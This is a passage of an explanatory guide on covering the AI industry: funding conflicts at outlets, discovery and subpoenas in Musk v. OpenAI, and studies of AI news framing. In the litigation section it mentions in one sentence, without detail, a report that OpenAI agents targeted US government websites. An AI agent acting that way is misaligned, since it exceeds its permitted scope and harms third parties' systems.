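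If the reported facts are right, the Times should still have added a note, because a shareholder in the company Sun was writing about had paid her. That is a closer connection than the one NBC disclosed. The allegation comes from a chain of outlets, and ZeroHedge had published no response from the Times, so readers should look for the residency's own list of journalists before repeating the claim.

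### The same test for AI companies' money

OpenAI has an obvious interest in its own reputation and in how governments regulate it. Tom Rubin, its chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the local news partnerships were consistent with the company's mission and showed that the technology "can benefit society". His account is compatible with Tofel's view that people inside OpenAI almost certainly see the spending as marketing, which may also soften support for regulation or taxes.

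OpenAI's grants go to newsrooms that want to use AI, and usually not to the people who report on it. The American Journalism Project has a firewall much like Tarbell's, since its *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms it supports. But an outlet that has used OpenAI's money to build its app on OpenAI's products may grow used to them and find it harder to take the case against them seriously.

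The Contrarian argues that licensing deals make it dangerous for outlets to criticise the companies that pay them. The argument is plausible, but some coverage is evidence against it. The Atlantic, which has a licensing deal, published an essay by Charlie Warzel that accused the AI industry's leaders of holding the public "hostage", as quoted in The Week. Axios, which OpenAI pays, ran the headline that credited OpenAI with the primary victories of a super PAC the company was trying to distance itself from. These two examples can't show that the money has no effect, just as a few stories critical of Anthropic can't clear Tarbell, because editors rarely disclose which stories they decided not to pursue.

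Axios disclosed its own deal with OpenAI at the end of its article on OpenAI's grants, listing the licence, the money for local newsrooms and the AI tools. Readers need the same disclosure under ordinary stories about an OpenAI product or lawsuit, where they have less reason to think about the outlet's income.

The Seattle Times and The San Francisco Standard have ties to both sides, as Tarbell partners and members of the Lenfest programme. These conflicts of interest don't necessarily cancel out, because the Tarbell tie may affect how a reporter covers AI, while the Lenfest tie may affect how managers think about the company that helps pay for their technology.

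### Publishers that are suing

The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. This creates a conflict of interest in the opposite direction, because a publisher that could win damages has a financial reason to portray OpenAI as a company that breaks rules. OpenAI argues its side on a page called *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a title that presents the company's own account as neutral.

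Reporters on a newspaper's AI desk don't usually run its lawsuits, and a large publisher can't stop covering a major company because the two are in court. The reasonable response is to disclose the suit in each relevant story and rely on evidence that others can check. For example, OpenAI confirmed the Times's report that OpenAI agents had targeted US government websites, so the Times's lawsuit against the company is a poor reason to doubt that they did.

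### Who funds the specialist outlets

Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer says its funders don't choose or review its stories, and it promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder. Its staff can't own shares in companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly.

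The outlet's funders are concerned about AI risk, and its declared premise reflects the same concern, so readers should expect it to take the subject seriously. But it doesn't always side with groups that share that concern, as its reporting on undisclosed donors showed.

Obsolete also takes money from funders with an interest in AI safety, so readers should be careful with Garrison Lovely's interpretations of OpenAI executives' motives. His quotations from messages and public posts are easier to check.

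Taylor Lorenz is an independent journalist, and nothing obliges her to publish accounts or a list of backers. Readers have to rely on what she or her publisher discloses about who paid for each investigation. The funding may also differ between investigations, since she worked with WIRED on one and with Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project on another.

Johnston has a conflict of interest unrelated to funding. Futurism reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and other critics, so he already had a personal dispute with the company when he investigated the fake news site he suspected was connected to it. The dispute matters little for his evidence from the site's code, but more for his inferences about who was behind the site.

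Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and co-hosts *Machine Gods*, has a fiancé who works at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker quotes him disclosing this on air, midway through an interview with an adviser to the company. Under Transformer's rules he probably couldn't cover Anthropic directly. Platformer had also worked with Tarbell before the *Machine Gods* grant, and Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions, according to Abu-Fadel. Roose was in a position to know about his own show, but Tarbell had just given it $480,000.

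## Lawsuits as a source of documents and a pressure on sources

OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, though Johnston was not a party to the case. Such lawsuits put internal company documents on the public record, where reporters can read them. They also let a company demand documents from people who talk to reporters.

### How discovery works

In a US civil case, discovery is the stage at which each party must hand over documents the other side requests and answer questions under oath in sessions called depositions. The requests must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the work they cause must be proportional to what is at stake. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas stated this rule in an *Order* (2026) when Musk's companies X and xAI wanted documents from OpenAI for a suit against Apple.

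A party can also subpoena documents or testimony from someone outside the case. A subpoena has the force of a court order, but in federal cases a lawyer can issue one without asking a judge first. The recipient can negotiate a narrower request or ask the court to quash (cancel) the subpoena. The *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025) is a typical example. Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to work at OpenAI, and people suing OpenAI over copyright wanted to question him. His lawyers argued that he was an outsider with no unique information, that the plaintiffs had not tried to get the same information from OpenAI, and that a deposition would be an undue burden. If the judge refused to quash the subpoena, they wanted limits on the deposition's length and scope.

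Most material exchanged in discovery stays confidential, usually under a protective order that both sides accept. A document becomes public when one side files it with the court or shows it at trial and the judge doesn't seal it. Reporters can download federal filings from PACER, the courts' online database.

A filed exhibit has several advantages over a leak for a reporter. It usually comes from the company's own files, and a witness can confirm under oath that it is genuine. The reporter can quote it at length without exposing a source. In most states, the law also protects a fair and accurate report of a court record against a libel claim. That protection covers a plaintiff's unproven allegations too, so a legally protected report may still repeat false statements.

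### What Musk v. OpenAI put on the record

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then withdrew the case and sued again in federal court that August. He alleged that they "stole a charity" by adding a for-profit arm to a nonprofit.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the two sides submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, including Brockman's personal journal. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* called one journal entry from November 2017 the most damaging evidence against the company. In it, Brockman wrote that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was going to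 become a for-profit benefit corporation months later.

Brockman wrote this privately and against his own interest, so it is strong evidence of what he thought that month. It is weaker evidence of a plan to mislead donors, because people use journals to think through options they may never take. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, more than a year after the entry.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. The ruling meant there was a real dispute to try, and reporters should not describe it as a finding that Musk was right. In March 2025 she had refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, writing that the emails Musk relied on, "though highly suggestive", were not enough by themselves. She called it "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have limited how OpenAI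 could use them, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

The exhibits were awkward for Musk too. Gonzalez Rogers saw evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had wanted this as early as 2017, provided he controlled the company, and that he left when the others refused. In text messages, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed a joint bid for OpenAI. Court filings from August 2025 indicated that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made an offer, as Fortune (2026) reported.

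Witnesses added details that document requests probably would not have produced. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and an executive at Musk's companies, described how she had kept Musk informed about OpenAI after he left. Her testimony also revealed that their romantic relationship had lasted far longer than the public knew. That made it reasonable to ask how independent of Musk she had been while she was on the board.

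The documents show that several founders, including Musk, had discussed a for-profit company by 2017, that at least one had private doubts about what OpenAI could honestly claim, and that the founders disagreed over who would be in charge. This makes it harder to fully accept either Musk's account, that he was a donor whose charity the other founders took, or OpenAI's, that its mission never changed.

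### What each side leaves out

Each side files the documents that help its case. OpenAI began before discovery, in March 2024, when it published some of Musk's old emails on its website. In one, which Fortune (2024) quoted, Musk wrote that the project "needs billions per year immediately". The email supports OpenAI's claim that he knew the project needed a great deal of money. It doesn't show what he would have accepted in return, and readers could not see the emails OpenAI had left out.

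Musk's lawyers had the same freedom to choose passages from Brockman's journal. A reporter can partly correct for this by reading the whole exhibit instead of just the sentence quoted in a lawyer's brief, and by checking how the other side responds. These steps still won't reveal pages that both sides chose not to file.

Judges can force a party to give documents to the opposing lawyers, though such an order does not itself make them public. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to provide documents about the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. In October he ordered Ilya Sutskever to hand over a "self-deleting" document called the "Brockman memo". Musk's lawyers had learned only from Sutskever's deposition that they could get it, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn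 over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).

Documents that surface in one lawsuit can also be obtained in another. The magistrate judge in the copyright cases against OpenAI ordered the company to produce Brockman's journal after it came to light in Musk's case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She later ordered OpenAI to hand over depositions from the Musk case too, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*. The New York Times is one of the plaintiffs, so its lawyers may be able to read parts of the journal that its reporters can't, since protective orders generally keep such material out of the newsroom.

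In July 2026 the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court to punish it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The accusers have a stake in the outcome, so the magistrate judge's earlier criticism carries more weight. She found that the employee OpenAI chose to answer for it was not properly prepared, and that a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

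### A verdict about timing

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that he could not claim for harm before August 2021, three years before the federal suit, and the jury found that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

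According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, the verdict form first required jurors to decide whether each claim was filed too late. Once they answered yes, their instructions were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched itself. "The whole thing ended on a calendar," James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told a reporter for Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

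Both sides then claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. OpenAI's web page on the dispute still states that the jury found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence". The jurors heard all the evidence, but they ruled only on the dates. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quoted a post in which Musk correctly said that they never reached the merits. In the same post, though, he wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the court had not decided.

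Reporters can therefore quote the exhibits as genuine, but they can't cite the verdict as proof that OpenAI kept its promises or broke them. More documents may come out, because Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open in August. By then the judge had sent both sides to mediation, which is confidential, so a settlement could end the case with much of the remaining evidence still private.

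### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

The same lawsuit led OpenAI to demand documents from groups that had criticised it. On 19 August 2025, while Johnston was travelling, a man came to his home with two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI's lawyers, one for Johnston and one for The Midas Project, of which he was the only employee. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed receiving subpoenas, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) gave the same number. OpenAI later complained about the funding of that story's author.

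Many of the subpoenas asked about money from Musk or other links to him. The recipients objected mainly to the other requests, which Field describes in four cases.

| Recipient | What else OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Every funding source, with dates and sums; all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure |
| Encode | All documents and communications about SB 53, California's AI transparency law, or its "potential impact on OpenAI" |
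| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | All documents and communications about SB 1047, or about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring |
| San Francisco Foundation | All its information on OpenAI's structure and governance |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Johnston said OpenAI had demanded all his communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Encode's Nathan Calvin said the company wanted his messages about SB 53 to lawmakers, students and former employees. A request for all communications about OpenAI's structure would cover emails to reporters even if the request never mentioned the press, so Johnston described its effect fairly. The subpoena's exact wording would show whether OpenAI's lawyers had singled out journalists.

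The demands put other people's private information at risk. Johnston had spoken confidentially with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, and he had private information about people who had signed an open letter to the company. Handing over everything would have shown OpenAI which former employees had talked to him, little more than a year after it released most former staff from exit agreements that forbade criticism.

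Calvin, who was served by a sheriff's deputy during dinner, called the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate critics. Serving papers at someone's home is ordinary. Landymore stressed the visits in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, but nothing in the article amounts to a threat beyond the legal demand itself. Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a subpoena in person on Mira Murati, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, according to Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*.

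The cost is a better reason for concern. Encode, which had three employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $20,000 legal bill would have used up more than a quarter of that income. Johnston said that every insurer he approached for legal cover refused him, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. That insurer's letter would be good evidence of harm, though it wouldn't show that OpenAI intended it.

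### OpenAI's explanation

In *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, Krietzberg (2025) reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. Kwon said Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case opposing the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind it. He said the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring, so Musk might be funding them too. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether their backers owned stakes in competitors.

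The idea of hidden coordination had some basis, since Musk had approached Zuckerberg in private. He had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk* reported that OpenAI had countersued him over an "unlawful campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation". If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, the payments would have been evidence of such a campaign.

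OpenAI had much less reason to suspect most of the individual groups. It connected Musk to CANI partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said the street used to be called Tesla Street. Kwon suggested that The Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston answered that it was 19 months old. If he wrote that in October 2025, the group dates from about March 2024, weeks after Musk's first suit, so his answer doesn't refute Kwon on the timing. But the timing is weak evidence that Musk funded the group, and Johnston said he had never spoken to Musk or taken his money.

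### What the court decided

The reported rulings on the scope of discovery concern Musk's bid for OpenAI and Meta's role in it, not the nonprofits. According to Quartz, OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June 2025 and relied on a 9 July order that treated the bid as relevant to the first part of the case. In August a judge said the court was reconsidering, after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery on both subjects for now.

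Field cites the judge's remark as a sign that the court was sceptical of OpenAI's demands. The court was sceptical, but it did not throw out the subpoenas to the nonprofits. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for after lawyers told him the requests were unreasonable, and such disputes often end this way. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, about five weeks after the ruling. A reporter could compare that subpoena with the ruling to see whether OpenAI was still pursuing subjects the court had told it to leave for later.

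### What reporter's privilege doesn't cover

Reporter's privilege is a legal protection that lets journalists refuse to identify confidential sources or hand over unpublished material. In federal civil cases it comes mainly from court decisions, and a judge can override it if the information matters enough to the case and the party seeking it can't get it elsewhere.

The privilege belongs to the journalist and does little to protect copies of her messages in a source's inbox. Suppose a reporter emails an advocacy group to say that two former OpenAI employees have described a safety test, and asks whether the group has heard the same. She can invoke the privilege if OpenAI subpoenas her, but if it subpoenas the group, the group may have to hand over her email. OpenAI would then learn what she is working on and that two former employees have talked, as well as their names if she included them.

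An advocacy group can argue that the request is irrelevant or too broad, or that the constitutional right of association protects its donors and private strategy. A group that publishes investigations may also be able to claim reporter's privilege. In *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993), the federal appeals court that covers California extended that privilege to the author of an investigative book. The Midas Project could make a similar argument about its research for *The OpenAI Files*, though a judge might see its staff as campaigners rather than journalists.

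Reporters can reduce the risk by asking sensitive questions over the phone and not mentioning other sources in emails. Deleting old messages is more dangerous, because destroying relevant ones can break the law once a source has received a subpoena or expects one.

The government can also subpoena reporters directly. In July 2026, the Trump administration subpoenaed New York Times journalists after the paper reported security concerns about the president's refurbished aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Times journalists subpoenaed as Trump escalates pressure on media* (2026). Federal agents delivered some of the subpoenas to the journalists' homes. CPJ, a press freedom group, demanded that the government withdraw them. The Times is a large company with its own lawyers, but a small nonprofit that receives a demand for its emails with reporters may have no lawyer, and the reporters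 may not find out about the demand.

### Ordinary litigation or an attempt to silence critics

A reporter can learn very little from the fact that OpenAI subpoenaed only critics. Anyone Musk was secretly paying to attack the company would also have been a critic, so an honest investigation would have started with much the same list. The content of the requests is more informative. A lawyer looking for Musk's money would ask about payments from him, his companies and his intermediaries, and about any instructions that came with them. A lawyer could defend asking for all of a group's donors by arguing that Musk might have used a front, though such a request exposes many people who have nothing to do with him.

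The requests about state bills are much harder to explain. Encode's messages to California lawmakers about SB 53 had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk, but they could have been useful to OpenAI's lobbyists. Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin said OpenAI had written to the governor to "gut" the bill. By either account, OpenAI was trying to influence the bill and then asked for the private communications of a group on the other side. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such demands might suit a fight between huge companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

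Reporters can also look at what OpenAI tried before it sent subpoenas. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her organisation met OpenAI's representatives months before OpenAI subpoenaed it and told them it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI could have asked for a signed statement rather than take her word for it. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money. Grimmelmann suggested that the company could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

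Another explanation is that outside lawyers drafted the requests too broadly and executives paid little attention. This is less convincing because Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas after Calvin had drawn attention to the SB 53 request, whereas OpenAI had apologised within days when its exit agreements leaked. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, did object, writing that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

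If OpenAI's subpoenas had turned up payments from Musk to the seven groups, the company would have had good reason to publicise them. Its web page on the dispute accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Zuckerberg, but it doesn't name any of the nonprofits. This makes it less likely that the subpoenas turned up such payments, although OpenAI may still have been sincere in looking for them.

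On this evidence, OpenAI had a legitimate question about Musk's funding, but its requests went well beyond that question, most clearly on SB 53. The evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to silence anyone. Internal messages about why it wanted the SB 53 documents could show whether it did, but attorney-client privilege would probably protect many of them from discovery. Johnston kept publishing investigations of the industry, but it is harder to know how many former employees decided not to talk to him, or to a reporter, after learning that OpenAI had asked for his messages.

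## What studies of AI news coverage find

In a content analysis, researchers collect hundreds or thousands of published stories, sort them by fixed rules and report how often each kind appears. Critics of AI coverage usually argue from a few examples instead, as the Washington Examiner did when it described the Tarbell fellows' stories without giving totals. Researchers can't count the stories that reporters never wrote because a source stayed silent.

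Many of these studies are about framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress. This choice affects how readers understand the subject. Equally accurate stories about a company's new hiring software could stress the money it saves, the applicants it wrongly rejects, or competition with China.

### How researchers code thousands of stories

Researchers begin with a codebook that defines each category. Coders then read and label the stories, and usually two people label the same ones separately so that researchers can measure how often they agree. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Hand coding is slow, so samples tend to be small. High agreement shows only that the coders apply the rules in the same way, and two people who trained together can make the same mistake.

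A language model can label tens of thousands of stories. Researchers compare its labels with those people gave a smaller set of stories, and often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that the model found). If 100 stories mention job losses and a model flags 120 stories, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 score is 0.82 out of a possible 1.

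A model may repeat the same labeling mistake thousands of times, and a larger sample won't average it out as it might a tired person's scattered mistakes. Labels can also change with the wording of the instructions or the choice of model.

### From product launches to warnings

In 2018 Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight months of AI stories in six British outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. *Making Robots Public* (2019), a Wolfson College, Cambridge announcement of a talk by Brennen, lists the outlets as the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of Wired. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

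The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* also found that more sources came from industry than from any other group, and that coverage often amplified self-interested claims about AI's value. The 60% figure shows what prompted the stories, but a story about a product launch can still be sceptical. The finding about amplification depends more on the researchers' judgement of what the stories said.

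In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) called the public conversation about AI "part hype, part hysteria, part thoughtful debate". The release of ChatGPT later changed how much reporters wrote about AI and what they emphasized.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The study used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the US, Britain and India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise.

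A program labelled the situations described in 49,120 sentences about AI. For example, a sentence about artists who warn against AI images contains a warning, a speaker and a topic. The share of articles with at least one label for danger, or for a related subject such as deception or crime, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people coded 400 of the danger sentences by hand. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other judged that it was in 31% and 67.5%.

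Part of the rise to 44.8% may come from articles mentioning AI more often. The average rose from 8.8 mentions before the launch to 11.8 after it, so each article had more chances to include a danger sentence. The share of all labels that concerned danger avoids this problem, and it still rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, so the later sample contains far more of them.

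The data suggest that the later coverage was more about danger, but they give less support to Ryazanov and colleagues' stronger claim that it was more alarmist. A reporter who quotes a scientist's warning isn't necessarily being alarmist, and much of the increase concerned fraud and cheating at school, which chatbots had made easier. But vague references to AI as a threat also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences about danger, and "alarmist" is a fairer word for some of those.

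### Which dangers the press reports

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos published two studies in 2025 of the AI harms that the press covers. Both used English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the harms in each story and then sorted the summaries into categories.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered 27 countries and found 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm. About half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination. Existential risks, such as human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24%, and environmental risks in 1.86%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%)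 and environmental risks less often (0.7% versus 2.4%).

GPT-4o was the weak point of this study. Two of the researchers hand-coded 1,060 summaries with an agreement of 0.97, so the categories were clear to them. Measured against their labels, the model's F1 score was only 0.60, and they judged 14.6% of its answers plainly wrong. They therefore reported only six broad categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the right cases. The 7.24% figure for existential risks is approximate, but the true share would have to be at least three times as high to rival the roughly 25% for economic risks.

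*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a shorter list of seven categories, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. The study covered six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles about harms but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use of AI appeared most often in Australia (38.6%) and least often in the United States (31.1%).

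The researchers also sorted American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. These percentages alone would be misleading, because the category combines nearly opposite complaints. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives and a Google model that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

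Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets. Because of paywalls and missing pages, the researchers could retrieve just 17.5% of the articles they had identified, so their results describe the news that people can read for free.

### Caution in North America

Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. (Andrew Piper, of McGill University, is not Kelsey Piper, the reporter who obtained OpenAI's exit papers.) The study used 12,924 stories from 12 outlets, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 were comparison stories that turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else.

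The researchers had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each summarize the moral of every story and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted a story as cautionary if any keyword was on a list of 13, which included "risk", "safety" and "privacy". North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than those from the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative each story was.

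The researchers conclude that the caution mostly reflects a general negativity in North American news, not a special worry about AI. In North America, the models rated 40.8% of the comparison stories as negative, compared with 33.1% of the AI stories. Both figures were well above those for the other regions.

The measure of negativity is flawed because both published versions of the question ask how a story represents AI rather than whether the story is negative overall. The question is an odd one to ask about a story on another subject, and the answers are a poor guide to the tone of the news in general. The wording also makes the smaller gap after adjusting for negativity less surprising. Stories that present AI badly often have a cautionary moral, so the adjustment will shrink differences in cautionary morals whatever their cause.

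The list of keywords is also debatable. It includes "trust", "fairness" and "security", which a model might choose for a story that praises an AI system. The two models also differed. By the paper's estimates, the odds that GPT-4o gave a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's, a difference as large as most of those between regions. Both models coded every story, so this gap can't explain why regions differed, but it makes any single figure for "cautionary" coverage unreliable.

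After the adjustment, Chinese and Indian coverage was still measurably less cautionary than North American coverage, but Middle Eastern coverage was not. The Chinese sample consists of the South China Morning Post and the state-run China Daily, both in English. State control or a wish to impress foreign readers could explain their optimism just as well as journalistic culture could.

The four North American newspapers were The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and Canada's Globe and Mail, all of which charge for subscriptions. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded such papers, so the two studies cover different parts of the American press.

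### Hype and fear

Critics accuse the press of hyping AI by repeating companies' claims about their products, and of spreading fear about remote or exaggerated dangers. Both charges can be true of the same article, such as one that repeats an executive's warning that his next model might destroy humanity.

Most of the evidence for hype concerns whom reporters quote. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier counts, including one in which The New York Times quoted representatives of technology companies 67% of the time and representatives of civil society 6%. This shows that reporters depend on industry sources, but they may quote a company to challenge it.

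Stories about danger became more common after ChatGPT, and large North American papers stress caution, which supports the complaint that AI coverage is fearful. But more than nine in ten of the articles about harms in the 27-country study did not mention existential risks, so the figures do not support the more specific complaint that extinction dominates the coverage.

None of these counts can show whether the press writes too much or too little about danger, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. Researchers could check coverage of some subjects against outside records, for example by comparing the number of stories about AI fraud with recorded losses, or by checking how many of the product claims that newspapers printed in 2022 came true. There is no such record for extinction. All the stories in the danger and caution studies also appeared before November 2024, so they predate the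 attack on Hugging Face and the other failures of 2026.

### Counting regulatory capture in news stories

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and her colleagues also used news stories to study regulatory capture. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports and earlier research, and listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture.

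| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying; economic threats against a government |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who take industry jobs or own shares in companies they regulate |
| Market influence | 4 | Industry groups that set standards by themselves; recruiting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws; retaliation against whistleblowers |
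| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hyping technology; playing down harms; governments that adopt the industry's framing |

The researchers then coded 100 stories by hand and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. About half the stories also contained an argument that served to justify the mechanisms, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 stories) or is red tape (15).

The researchers drew 25 of the 100 stories at random from 100 articles they had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. In a summary on the lab's website, Birhane and colleagues say that all 100 stories were published around these events, but in the paper they say this only of the 75 Reuters stories.

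The researchers drew those 75 stories from 24,629 search results. They kept only Reuters stories with certain words in the title, such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "summit", then picked out the ones relevant to AI regulation by hand and sampled from those. They found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75. This share applies to stories about AI regulation, not to AI news in general.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories from the researchers' forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. These differences do not show in the combined total of 249. They must come mainly from the choice of stories, since the same coders used the same list for both sets.

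The coders also often disagreed at first. Two team members labelled each story separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories, some of the same ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. Perfect agreement is hard with 27 options and several labels per story, but the lack of any overlap on more than a third of the stories suggests that the definitions left a lot to the coders' judgment.

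The pairs then discussed each disagreement and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. In one case, a coder classed a partnership between the AI company Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of government. The team decided that only explicit threats should count as coercion and removed the label. Discussion helps coders catch evidence they missed, but another team might have settled the same cases differently. A fairer test would be to give the finished codebook to people who didn't help write it.

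Birhane and colleagues count each tactic that a story reports as an instance, so lobbying counts even if it doesn't produce a rule that serves the industry. By their definition, a company's lobbying for stricter rules would count too. They state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the tactics changed any rule. They also argue that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which may be right, but the 249 instances can't establish that.

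### What news stories can show

A count based on news stories ranks companies' tactics partly by how visible they are. Reporters attend the summits where executives complain about red tape, but a private meeting with a regulator gets into the news only if someone finds out about it. That helps explain why lobbying was so rare in the Reuters stories, although thousands of people lobby on AI in the United States.

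Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Reuters stories around the first three events contained about two mechanisms each, and those around the Paris summit in early 2025 contained about three. Companies may have become more aggressive, or reporters may have started paying more attention to their tactics. Lobbying registers and officials' meeting records for the same months could help separate these explanations.

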